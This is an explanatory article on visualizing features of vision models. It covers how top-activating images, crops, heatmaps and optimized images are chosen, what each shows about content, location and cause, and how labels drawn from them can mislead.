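# Showing what an image feature detects: example images, crops, heatmaps and optimized images

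## What a visual feature is and what a picture of it has to show

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes many intermediate quantities before producing an output, such as a class label. Many of these quantities rise for one kind of visual content, such as stripes, wheels, fur or printed text, and these are called features of the model. Features come without labels, so to find out what one responds to, a researcher runs many images through the model, records the feature's value on each, and then looks at pictures chosen or made using those values. Researchers mostly use four kinds of picture: whole dataset images on which the feature reaches its highest values, crops around the strongest response, heatmaps laid over images, and synthetic images whose pixels an optimizer has adjusted to increase the value. A viewer learns different things from each, especially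 about which part of an image raises the feature's value.

### Channels, tokens and sparse features

Most of the early studies examined convolutional networks. A layer of such a network slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter applies the same weights at every position and produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Papers from the period also call a channel a unit, neuron or feature map. A channel is a natural candidate for a feature because it measures the same thing everywhere in the image.

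Vision transformers cut an image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) treats each patch the way a language model treats a word. An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns the values into a vector, and the model adds a second vector for the patch's position to make a patch token. Later layers update the tokens but keep their number and order, so each final token still corresponds to a known square of the image. The model also carries a class token, an extra vector that starts out the same for every image and has no place on the grid. Its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

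A feature's activation map for an image is the grid of its values at each patch token. For the 224-pixel image, the map is 14 by 14, with 196 values. It is coarse because each value covers a block of 256 pixels. Channels of convolutional networks also have activation maps, on grids whose size depends on the layer. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied networks whose last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 positions. A feature computed on the class token has no activation map because it has only one value per image.

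The simplest quantity to compute at a position is one coordinate, or channel, of the model's own vector there, but a single channel often responds to several unrelated things. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) showed a channel that fired on both dog faces and arrays of dots. Researchers call such a channel polysemantic, and the current remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each token as a few active features out of thousands. Its encoder takes a token h and computes z = ReLU(W(h − b)), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is one feature, and z is much longer than h. A decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes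 a version trained to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared error keeps the rebuilt token accurate, and the λ term pushes most entries of z to zero.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained SAEs on all patch tokens of about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection. Most of their SAEs have 7,680 features, ten for every coordinate of the token, and allow only 38 to be active at any one token. A photo with 196 patches can therefore have at most 7,448 active values across the 7,680 features, or about one active patch per feature on average. So an SAE feature's activation map on a random photo is usually close to empty, and a researcher has to search a large dataset to find images where it is not.

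SAE features are supposed to be cleaner than raw coordinates, but how much cleaner is unsettled. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE on the spatial positions of a convolutional aircraft classifier. Blurring the regions marked by selected features lowered the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did, so those features capture something the classifier uses. But the paper warns that the features may be polysemantic and context-dependent, and that they only partially match human-defined aircraft parts.

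### Content, location and cause

Suppose the 224-pixel image shows a dog on a lawn, and one feature's activation map peaks in the fifth row and ninth column, on the dog's ear. That cell covers pixel rows 65 to 80 and pixel columns 129 to 144. A person looking at a picture of this feature may want to know any of three things. The first is the content, meaning what kind of thing raises the value. It could be ears, fur, brown curves, dogs, or dogs outdoors, and a single image isn't enough to tell which. The second is the location, meaning where on the grid the value is high, which the map shows directly. The third is the cause, meaning which pixels made the value high, so that changing them would lower it. The ear is a reasonable guess, but the value was computed through several layers that also took in pixels from elsewhere, so it may depend mostly on the muzzle or even the grass.

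Zeiler and Fergus (2013) reported an early real case of this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They showed the nine image patches that activated a channel most strongly, each beside a projection of the activation back to pixels, made by running the network's operations in reverse. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed grass in the background and left out the foreground objects.

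In a convolutional network, the architecture alone limits which pixels can affect a unit's value. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) defines the receptive field of a unit as the set of input pixels that are "path-connected" to it, meaning that a chain of connections leads from the pixel to the unit. A pixel outside the field cannot change the unit's value. With filters that move one pixel at a time, each additional layer of k by k filters widens the field by k − 1 pixels, so 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters give a field 41 pixels across.

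Pixels inside the field differ greatly in how much they influence the unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence as the partial derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel, and defines the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with non-negligible influence. Central pixels have more influence because they reach the unit through many paths, while pixels near the edge have very few. With n layers of equal weights and no nonlinearity, the influence approaches a Gaussian bell curve whose standard deviation in each direction is √(n(k² − 1)/12), where k is the filter width. For 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters, the standard deviation is about 3.7 pixels in a field 41 pixels wide. At 80 layers, the field is 161 pixels wide but the standard deviation has only doubled. Nonlinearities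 disturb the bell shape somewhat, and the effective field of some networks grows during training. Still, when Zhou and colleagues covered small parts of images and recorded how the values changed, they also found that trained channels draw on much less than their theoretical field. A crop around the peak is therefore a sensible picture of a convolutional feature.

A vision transformer has no comparable limit. Its self-attention layers let each token take in information from all the others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe these layers as global, whereas every layer of a convolutional network has locality built in. After one self-attention layer, the token at the dog's ear may carry information from all 196 patches, so its receptive field is the entire image. The architecture therefore doesn't force a feature to peak where its cause is, and Han and colleagues found transformer features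 whose peak and cause lie in different parts of the picture.

To find the cause, we need an attribution map, which scores each region of the input by its contribution to the feature's value. Some methods propagate derivatives or similar scores back from the feature to the input. Others cover or remove parts of the image and measure how far the value drops. The methods do not all give the same map, and Colin and colleagues treat theirs as a proxy for the truth. If each patch gets a score, the running example again has 14 by 14 scores, so an attribution map can look like an activation map. But a bright cell in an activation map means the feature's value is high there, while a bright cell in an attribution map means that cell's content contributed to a value that may be at a different cell.

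Papers use these terms inconsistently. Han and colleagues use "effective receptive field" for the attribution scores of one feature on one image, whereas Luo and colleagues mostly present it as an average over inputs. Colin and colleagues divide understanding a feature into knowing what it represents and knowing where it fires, but their heatmaps for "where" come from an attribution method, so they show what caused the feature to fire more than where it fired. Class-token features have no location in the image. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) therefore have to use gradients to trace such a feature back to the patches before they can show which parts of the image it relates to.

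### How the four formats came about

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) first considered whole images. They wrote that the simple way to characterize a unit is to find the dataset samples that activate it most, called exemplars. But they noted that it is unclear how many exemplars to keep and how to combine them, and that perhaps only part of each input contributes to the high activation, which is hard to determine by inspection.

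Their alternative was the optimized image, which many later papers call a feature visualization. They started with random pixels and changed them step by step along the gradient that raises the unit's activation, while keeping the input's overall magnitude fixed. On small networks for handwritten digits and 12-pixel patches of natural scenes, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. On convolutional networks, the plain method gives noisy pictures, so later researchers added constraints to make them clearer. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting dispute over whether the clearer pictures still show what the network responds to.

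Crops became common with the convolutional networks of 2013. Zeiler and Fergus printed image patches next to their projections, and noted that Donahue and colleagues had shown such patches the same year. Girshick and colleagues left out the projections and used a single channel as if it were an object detector. They ranked about 10 million candidate regions by the channel's activation, removed overlapping duplicates, and displayed the top regions with the receptive field drawn in white.

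The heatmap grew out of attempts to mark the region responsible for a channel's activation while keeping the rest of the image. Zhou and colleagues used the channel's activation map to segment exemplars. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarged the map to the size of the image by interpolation and kept only positions where the value was in the channel's top 0.5 percent over the whole dataset. An overlay shows the same enlarged map, without the cut-off, in semi-transparent colour on top of the image.

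### Names that rest on pictures

People look at these pictures mainly to name features, and other claims then rest on the names. For each channel, Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 segmented images that activated it most. The workers wrote down a common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours up to whole scenes. The researchers kept the channels for which more than 75 percent of the images fitted, which were around 60 percent of the channels in each layer. From these they concluded that a network trained only on scene categories had formed object detectors. Much of the data behind this conclusion consists of the workers' descriptions of the segmented images.

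Bau and colleagues objected that visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted". Their program instead compared each channel's mask with a library of labelled concepts and gave the channel the label with the greatest overlap. The label still depended on the method used to assign it. The program labelled one channel in the fourth layer "crosswalk", while a human annotator wrote "horizontal lines", so whether a researcher believes the channel detects streets or stripes depends on which label they trust. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues went back to pictures and asked raters whether a phrase described most of 15 highlighted patches. Among the interpretable channels of the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human ones.

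The habit has carried over to SAEs. Gu and colleagues describe looking at top images and regions as the common way to interpret an SAE feature. They show features that peak on nearly the same images in nearly the same places but encode different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. A viewer can't notice this ambiguity from the pictures, and feeling sure of a feature's name is weak evidence that the name is right. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, which covered six transformers, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, at 3.68 on a five-point scale. Yet their descriptions of those features agreed with one another less than their descriptions of any other model's features.

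## Whole images that activate a feature most

To choose whole images for a feature, a researcher reduces the feature's activation map on each image in a dataset to a single score, sorts the images by score and displays the top k. The number shown is usually small. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) uses 5 images per feature, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) uses 10, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses 20. The method of reducing the map to a score can change which images a viewer sees.

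### From a grid of values to one score

Write a_p(I) for the feature's value at patch p of image I, and N for the number of patches. Researchers mostly use one of two rules:

s_max(I) = max over p of a_p(I)

s_mean(I) = (1/N) Σ_p a_p(I)

Suppose two photographs have 196 patches each. In image A, one patch has the value 8.0, four have 5.0 and the rest have zero. In image B, 40 patches have 3.0 and the rest have zero. Under the maximum rule, A ranks higher, with a score of 8.0 against 3.0. Under the mean rule, A scores (8.0 + 4 × 5.0)/196 = 0.14 and B scores (40 × 3.0)/196 = 0.61, so B ranks higher. B would still rank higher with only ten patches at 3.0. Dividing by the number of patches doesn't affect the order because every image has the same number, so the mean rule in effect ranks images by strength times area.

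The rule used to rank images can change how viewers describe the same feature. If ranking by maximum activation selects five streets, each with one sharp wheel in the corner, a viewer will probably write "wheel". If ranking by mean activation selects five walls of faintly round tiles, the viewer will probably write something like "round pattern". The maximum suits small things such as eyes, though a single unusual patch can put an image at the top. The mean suits textures and backgrounds, but an image with a small, strong response can rank too low to be shown.

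The mean seems to be the more common choice. Ferrando and colleagues call it typical, Borowski and colleagues used it for their channels, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses it for convolutional networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of one family of channels, took the largest value over positions. Chiaburu and colleagues use both rules in one paper. They pick the ten images for each feature by the patch average, but use the maximum to compute the image-level values for other measurements. A feature's pictures and its statistics can therefore be based on different images.

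The ranking rules agree for the sparsest features, because when only one patch per image is active, the sum equals the maximum. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that SAE features in early layers often fire on only one or a few patches. Ranking is easy when a single patch is active, but the whole image is nearly useless for showing what the feature detects, since one patch out of 196 is half a percent of the image. The problem gets worse at higher resolution. One of the encoders that Ferrando and colleagues studied divides each image into 4,096 patches, so a single patch is about 0.02 percent of the image.

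### What a whole image keeps and what it leaves unmarked

A whole image includes the surroundings of whatever raised the score. A patch of plain blue could be sky, water or paint, and the rest of the photograph usually shows which it is. The surroundings also show scale, so a viewer can tell a toy wheel from a lorry's, and position in the scene, such as whether a texture belongs to the ground or a wall. For this reason, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, which ranks patches instead of images, saves the full source photograph with each patch.

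Looking at natural images can also correct a plausible interpretation of a feature. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a channel that appeared to detect upward-facing curves but, confusingly, also responded at two other angles. Dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and the researchers concluded that the channel was better described as a detector of tilted circles.

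A whole image doesn't show which part of it raised the score. Viewers have to work that out from what the top images have in common, and because people usually take photographs of something, the most obvious common element is often the main object. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) allowed for this tendency to focus on the main object in an experiment reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of an image, each with a different region covered, and had to choose the copy that activated a channel more. The researchers also worked out how two imaginary participants would answer. One assumes that channels respond to the main object and always picks the copy that hides less of it. The other assumes that the centre matters most and picks the copy with the cover further from it.

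Vision-language models, which take images and answer in text, make a similar mistake when they label features from pictures. Ferrando and colleagues compared two ways of getting a label from such a model. They either showed it the feature's top five images or used steering, which means giving the model a blank white image, adding the feature's direction to its image encoder's activations at every position, and asking what it sees. They examined the 300 features for which the two labels differed most in how well they matched the feature's activation map. Steering often accurately described a background. For 125 of the 300 features in one encoder (42 percent), the label from the top images named an animal instead, even though a heatmap on each image showed where the feature was active. When the researchers covered every inactive patch, the count fell to 19 (6 percent). In one example, the label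 from the top images described a bird perched on a branch, while the label from steering described dense branches with dark berries.

The researchers chose these 300 features for their disagreement, so the 42 percent does not estimate the rate for features in general. Steering is also not a reliable standard of truth. In another test, a diffusion model generated images from the labels, and the researchers compared each image's feature score with that of a random photograph. For the Gemma 3 encoder, the generated image scored higher 79 percent of the time with labels from top images and heatmaps, but only 68 percent of the time with steering labels. Top images therefore gave better labels overall, but they still produced a recognizable kind of error. The drop from 125 to 19 is good evidence that this error came from the irrelevant parts of the photographs.

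### When the cause always comes with company

Covering the inactive patches works for the bird because the bird and the branches occupy different parts of the image. It helps much less when one possible cause lies inside the other. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued that dataset examples mix what causes a response with what merely accompanies the cause. They set top images beside optimized images for several features and asked whether one responded to baseballs or stripes, another to animal faces or snouts, and another to clouds or fluffiness. Zimmermann and colleagues make the same argument using a dog. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so natural examples may not let a viewer separate the influence of the eye from that of the face.

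Suppose a feature responds to dogs' eyes, and its top nine images all show dogs looking at the camera. "Eye", "face" and "dog" fit all nine equally well, so a viewer has no reason to prefer one label over the others. Ninety more photographs of the same kind wouldn't help. Borowski and colleagues found that people predict activations better from nine exemplars than from one, but extra exemplars can only help with this problem if some of them show one of these things without the others.

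Two kinds of photograph would help show whether a feature detects eyes or faces. One shows an eye without a face, such as an extreme close-up, but few datasets contain many of those. The other shows a face with the eyes shut or hidden by fur. If the feature detects eyes, a photograph of the second kind gets a low score and never appears among the top images, so the viewer doesn't see this evidence against the label "face". This is one reason some researchers also display weakly activating images.

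Sometimes a dataset contains an image that separates two properties that usually occur together, such as being a dog and having fur texture. Olah and colleagues show a feature whose optimized image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and curved edges. More varied optimized images suggested that the feature responded mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one of them was a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The spoon supports "fur texture" over "dog" more strongly than any number of additional dog images would.

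The images that most strongly activate a feature can also mislead. For one channel studied by Cammarata and colleagues, many of these images show clocks, and a viewer could easily conclude that the channel detects clocks. The researchers used attribution to check which parts of the images mattered, and found that it was the curves. The images had already been cropped to the size of the channel's receptive field, so cropping alone was not enough to show this. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, raise the same problem with aircraft, where top images may not show whether a feature responds to planes or only to planes in the sky.

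### The extreme top or the whole range

The top images also show only a tiny and unusual part of the feature's behaviour. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that optimized images show only extremes and could miss content that raises a feature to, say, 70 percent of its maximum. This criticism applies equally to the top five photographs.

*Curve Detectors* still has the most careful look at activations below the maximum, for channel 3b:379 in the convolutional network InceptionV1. The channel is active in only 11 percent of cases, and its positive values follow an exponential distribution, so strong responses are very rare. The researchers sampled random images at many levels of activation, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero, and arranged them in order. The strongest responses came from clear curves in the channel's preferred orientation, and weaker positive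 ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He drew a fixed number from each band of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and images with strong activations were nearly always curves. But strong activations are so rare that most of the images he called curves had activated the channel weakly or not at all. To judge how much each level of activation matters, the researchers multiplied the level by its frequency, which gives its contribution to the channel's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted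 for 55 percent of that output.

The remaining 45 percent is a lot for a channel with such a clear meaning. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the channel by mistake. Some evidence supports this: attribution revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, and he reported afterimages from looking at so many. But the result covers only one channel, labelled by one person who was also an author. The top images alone would have given the right name here, but would not have shown how much of the channel's output that name covers.

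How a researcher samples the activation range also affects how the feature appears. One method divides the range from zero to the highest observed value into ten equal intervals and draws random images from each. If the values are exponentially distributed and the highest is ten times the average active value, 63 percent of active images fall in the lowest interval and fewer than one in 10,000 in the highest. Sampling by interval therefore shows strong responses far more often than they occur, while a random draw from all active images would show almost only weak ones.

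La Rosa and colleagues used a program instead of viewers to measure how labels change across a channel's range of activation. It extends the labelling program of Bau and colleagues, which used only a channel's highest values. The extended version finds the best-matching logical combination of concepts for each band of activation. Changing the cut-off for the highest values changed the labels, and low and high activations tended to get different kinds of label. Labels for the lowest band may reveal little about the particular channel, though. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that most channels get the same labels there, often colours and backgrounds such as "Sky OR Blue", and that networks with random weights get similar ones. Yet masking lower activations changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones, so weak responses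 seem to affect the predictions even where their labels are uninformative.

A direct test would label the same vision features twice, once from their top images and once from images across the activation range, and score both labels over the whole range. Recent studies have run similar tests, but not this exact one. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared labels made from five of a feature's top 20 samples with labels made from five random samples. A model then used each label to predict activations on other samples, and the score measured how close the predictions were. For visual features, labels from top samples scored 0.160 and labels from random samples scored 0.140. The gap was much wider for text features, at 0.240 against 0.149. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that samples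 from the top tenth of activations, mixed with samples that did not activate the feature, worked better for labelling than samples from every activation level.

Both results favour using the top samples, but the way each study tested its labels also favours them. The first study scored its labels on other samples from the top 20, and the second on the top fifth plus inactive samples. Describing moderate responses well would not have raised a label's score in either study.

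The same bias affects the usual check with human raters, who see the top images and say whether a label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this check measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the named thing. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of dogs, and the eye feature responds strongly to 200 of them and to nothing else. The label "dog" fits every top image and gets a perfect score, although the feature does not respond strongly to the other 800 dogs. The rater approval rates that Bau and colleagues report are open to this objection.

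In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead scored labels by the correlation between a feature's activation and the presence of the named content, estimated over all images. Having raters judge every image would cost about $600 for one label of one feature, so they had raters judge a small sample of informative images and corrected for how they chose it. On two vision models, the best labels came from a method that describes a feature as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It beat recent methods in which a language model writes a description, usually from the top images. This suggests that labels made from top images lose some of their advantage when they are scored across all levels of activation. But the methods differ in much more than the images they use, so the study can't show how much of the difference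 comes from the choice of images.

### Near-duplicates and the dataset behind them

A viewer learns little more from ten exemplars that all look alike than from one. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* kept the 50 patches that most activated each feature, taken from photographs of 70 aircraft families. For a feature that the paper describes as the cockpit region of old warplanes, 78 percent of the 50 patches came from a single family, the DHC-1. Another feature seemed to respond to rear landing gear, but only on the Boeing 737. A viewer can't tell from these patches whether the feature responds to landing gear in general, and most strongly to the 737's, or to something peculiar to the 737.

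Some of the repetition probably comes from the ranking itself. The test set holds about 1,000 photographs, averaging roughly 14 per family, and each photograph is divided into 49 patches. If 39 of the top 50 patches come from one family, several are likely to come from the same photograph. Allowing only one patch per photograph would prevent this. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* takes the samples ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, which may reduce repetition but doesn't rule it out. Repetition can also make a feature look purer than it is. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses a model to judge whether a single visual feature explains all of the top 20 images, shown with their heatmaps, and twenty near-copies of one scene would easily pass that test.

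Exemplars can also show only what the dataset contains. If every image is of an aircraft, every feature will look like an aircraft feature. A feature for the struts between a biplane's wings might respond just as strongly to scaffolding, but the exemplars can't show this if the dataset has no photographs of scaffolding. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their labelling with smaller image collections and found that labels improved as the collection grew, with diminishing returns beyond about 15,000 images. That result is an average over features, and features for rare content may need a larger collection. If something appears in one photograph in 10,000, a collection of 15,000 contains one or two examples, and other images fill the remaining places in the top five.

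Even a very large collection of photographs may not contain what activates a feature most. Cammarata and colleagues drew simple artificial curves with varying orientation and curvature, and the best drawings activated the curve channels up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset.

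## Crops around the strongest response

A crop is the part of an example image around the point where the feature's value is highest. It removes most of the background, so viewers don't have to guess which part of the whole image raised the value. They tend to assume that the feature responds to whatever the crop shows. Whether they are right depends on the size of the crop and on whether anything outside it contributed to the value.

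### From a peak to a window

To cut a crop, the researcher finds the cell of the activation map with the highest value, works out which pixels it covers, and chooses a window around them. For a vision transformer with patches P pixels wide, the cell at row r and column c, counting from zero, covers pixel rows rP to (r + 1)P − 1 and pixel columns cP to (c + 1)P − 1.

In the same photograph of the dog on the lawn, a different feature peaks at row 5, column 9, by the same count. That is one cell below and one cell to the right of the ear, perhaps on an eye. With 16-pixel patches, the peak covers pixel rows 80 to 95 and columns 144 to 159. This patch is 0.5 percent of the image, and few people could tell what it shows. A 96 by 96 pixel window centred on it covers rows 40 to 135 and columns 104 to 199, which is 18 percent of the image. The window contains 25 whole patches and parts of 24 others.

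A window of that size fits around only 64 of the 196 cells. Around the others it would extend past the edge of the image, so the researcher has to shift it, trim it or pad it with a plain colour. Shifting moves the peak away from the centre of the crop, where viewers expect it.

The first step can also go wrong when patches tie for the maximum. In the earlier example, 40 patches in the image are all at 3.0, and software usually returns the first one it finds. A crop around that patch doesn't show how widely the feature responds. Crops therefore suit exemplars ranked by their maximum better than those ranked by their mean.

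### What a convolutional unit can see

In a convolutional network, the theoretical receptive field is the safest crop because it includes every pixel that could affect the unit. The earlier rule for its size assumed filters that move one pixel at a time. When earlier layers take larger steps, neighbouring units are several input pixels apart, and each new layer of k by k filters widens the field by (k − 1) times that spacing.

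Girshick and colleagues report a field of 195 by 195 pixels for units in the last pooling layer of their network, which takes a 227 by 227 pixel input. The rule gives the same size. The first layer has filters 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time, so its field is 11 and its spacing is 4. A pooling layer of width 3 and step 2 increases the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 and the spacing to 8. Filters of width 5 increase the field to 19 + 4 × 8 = 51, and a second pooling layer increases it to 67, with a spacing of 16. Three layers of width 3 add 32 pixels each, for 163, and the last pooling layer adds another 32, for 195.

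A box of 195 pixels covers 74 percent of that input, so cropping to the theoretical field removes little of the image. Girshick and colleagues describe a central unit's view as nearly global, while a unit near the edge has a smaller field because part of it falls outside the image. Neighbouring units are 32 pixels apart, so their boxes overlap by more than four fifths, and the viewer can hardly tell which unit responded most strongly.

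The effective receptive field gives a smaller window than the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues measured it in a network for labelling street scenes, whose theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. A disc 150 pixels across covers 7 percent of the area of the theoretical square.

An effective field has no sharp edge, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. In their experiments on artificial networks, Luo and colleagues included every pixel with more than 4.55 percent of the central pixel's influence. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) instead fits a Gaussian to the effective field of the last feature map in VGG-16, a convolutional network, and finds a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. Under that fit, a 96-pixel window contains about three quarters of the influence,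 and a window would have to be about 142 pixels wide to contain 95 percent.

These measurements describe a layer more than an individual feature. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) averages all of a layer's channels at one position, computes the gradient of that average with respect to each input pixel, discards negative values and averages the results over many images. Because the channels are averaged together, a channel that detects small dots gets the same window as one in the same layer that detects whole faces.

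### Finding the window by covering parts of the image

Zhou and colleagues measured a separate window for each channel, and they did so without gradients. They began with about 200,000 images, roughly half scenes and half objects, and then went through five steps:

1. They chose the images that activated the channel most.
2. They made about 5,000 copies of each one. Each copy had a single 11 by 11 patch of random pixels in a different place, and the places lay 3 pixels apart on a dense grid.
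3. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how much the activation changed from its value on the original image. A large change meant that the covered pixels mattered.
4. They arranged the changes by position, which gave one map per image.
5. They shifted each map so that the unit with the highest activation lay at the centre, and averaged the maps.

The average shows where the channel's evidence usually lies relative to its peak. Zhou and colleagues treated the area as a square and compared its side length with that of the theoretical receptive field. They did this for two networks of the same design, one trained to recognize scenes and the other objects.

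| Layer | Theoretical field (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolutional layer | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The theoretical receptive field is nearly right in the first pooling layer but far too large in the last, where the measured field is 72 pixels wide and the theoretical one is 195, so the measured field covers only 14 percent of the theoretical area. Girshick and colleagues used the same basic network design, so the white boxes they drew on their top regions are probably much larger than the area most of their channels use. Field size also varies between channels in the same layer, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in the last one, so a single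 window size would be too small for some channels and too large for others.

The procedure covers one small spot at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of a dog's eyes is enough to activate a channel, covering one barely changes the activation, and the map shows neither as important. Averaging also relies on the evidence lying at about the same distance and direction from the peak in every image. That is reasonable for a convolutional channel, but in a vision transformer, attention can bring in information from any patch, so a window around the peak may not contain the cause.

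### Fixed windows and cuts that follow relevance

For transformers, researchers often just choose a crop size. Colin and colleagues cut a 96 by 96 crop from each of a feature's nine top images to score people's written descriptions of the feature. They used CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, to compare each description with the crops. They centred each crop on the peak of an attribution map rather than the activation map, so the crops follow the estimated cause of the response. Their results were stable when they used the full images instead, which suggests that the choice of window matters little for this kind of automatic scoring. This doesn't show that people would learn the same thing from crops and full images, because the people in the study saw whole images with heatmaps.

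A cut can also follow the estimated cause in shape. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from one of the model's outputs, such as the score for "dog", and pass that score backwards as relevance. Each unit j holds some relevance R_j and divides it among its inputs:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

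Here z_ij is input i's activation times its weight, and z_j is the sum of these products over all inputs. If a unit's sum is 10 and one input contributed 6, that input receives 60 percent of the unit's relevance. At the layer under study, the method sets all relevance to zero except what passes through the chosen channel, then propagates the remainder down to the pixels. All but the relevant parts of each example are then masked. For one channel in a bird classifier, the visible pieces were all red, and for another they were all black or brown eyes.

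Achtibat and colleagues also choose the example images by relevance instead of activation. The crops then show which part of the image mattered when the channel contributed to a particular output, which need not be everything that raises the channel's value. One channel of an ImageNet classifier helped it recognize safes because many photographs of safes carry a faint watermark. In other classes that relied on the same channel, the researchers found that it picked up the whiskers in images of pumas and the web in images of spiderwebs. A viewer who saw only the crops for one class would probably give the channel a name that didn't fit the others.

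### Context the crop leaves out

A crop suggests that its content is enough to produce the response. Usually nobody has checked this, because the researcher cut the crop after the model had processed the whole image. Achtibat and colleagues describe a channel for an animal on a branch. For a photograph of a bee-eater, the channel's relevance came partly from lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and knobbly brown shapes, and partly from channels for colourful feathers. A tight crop would make the channel look like a detector of plumage if it showed only the bird, or of wood if it showed only the branch.

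*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* measures how much a feature's response at a patch depends on the surrounding patches. Each image is divided into 49 patches, so one patch covers about 2 percent of it. For eight hand-picked features, the study took the top 50 patches, blurred either the peak patch alone or the 3 by 3 block around it, and measured how far the feature's value fell at the peak. The average drop was 0.310 for the peak patch and 1.578 for the block, compared with 0.033 for a random patch and 0.286 for a random block.

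The peak patch matters much more than a random patch, but a crop of it alone leaves out most of what the feature depends on. How much it leaves out varies by feature. For the feature associated with the Boeing 737's rear landing gear, blurring one patch had 46 percent of the effect of blurring the block. For the feature associated with the windows of business jets, the figure was only 8 percent, perhaps because a row of windows spans several patches and the neighbouring patches still show the pattern.

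The random block is a somewhat unfair control because it sometimes covers the peak too. When the peak is away from the edge, 8 of the 48 other cells are its direct neighbours, and a block centred on any of them includes the peak patch. This makes the random figure too high, so the true difference is probably larger. Blurring nine patches also disturbs the image far more than blurring one, which may cause some of the drop.

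For the 100 features with the strongest top patches, the study saves the source photograph with each patch, so the missing context is still available. A person naming a feature can first look at the patch to see the local pattern and then at the photograph to see which part of the aircraft it belongs to. The resulting names are noticeably cautious. The landing-gear feature, for instance, has secondary activations on the engine region. The study didn't test whether people name features better with both pictures than with one. The source photographs also don't show complete scenes, because the researcher had already cropped them to the aircraft's bounding box.

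Researchers can also keep the surroundings but blur them. In a test with people, Zimmermann and colleagues blurred all but one patch of each example image.

### Feeding the crop back to the model

Researchers can check whether a crop is sufficient by running it through the model and comparing the feature's value with its value on the full image. If the value stays high, the surroundings were probably unnecessary, but if it drops sharply, the crop may have left out something the feature depends on.

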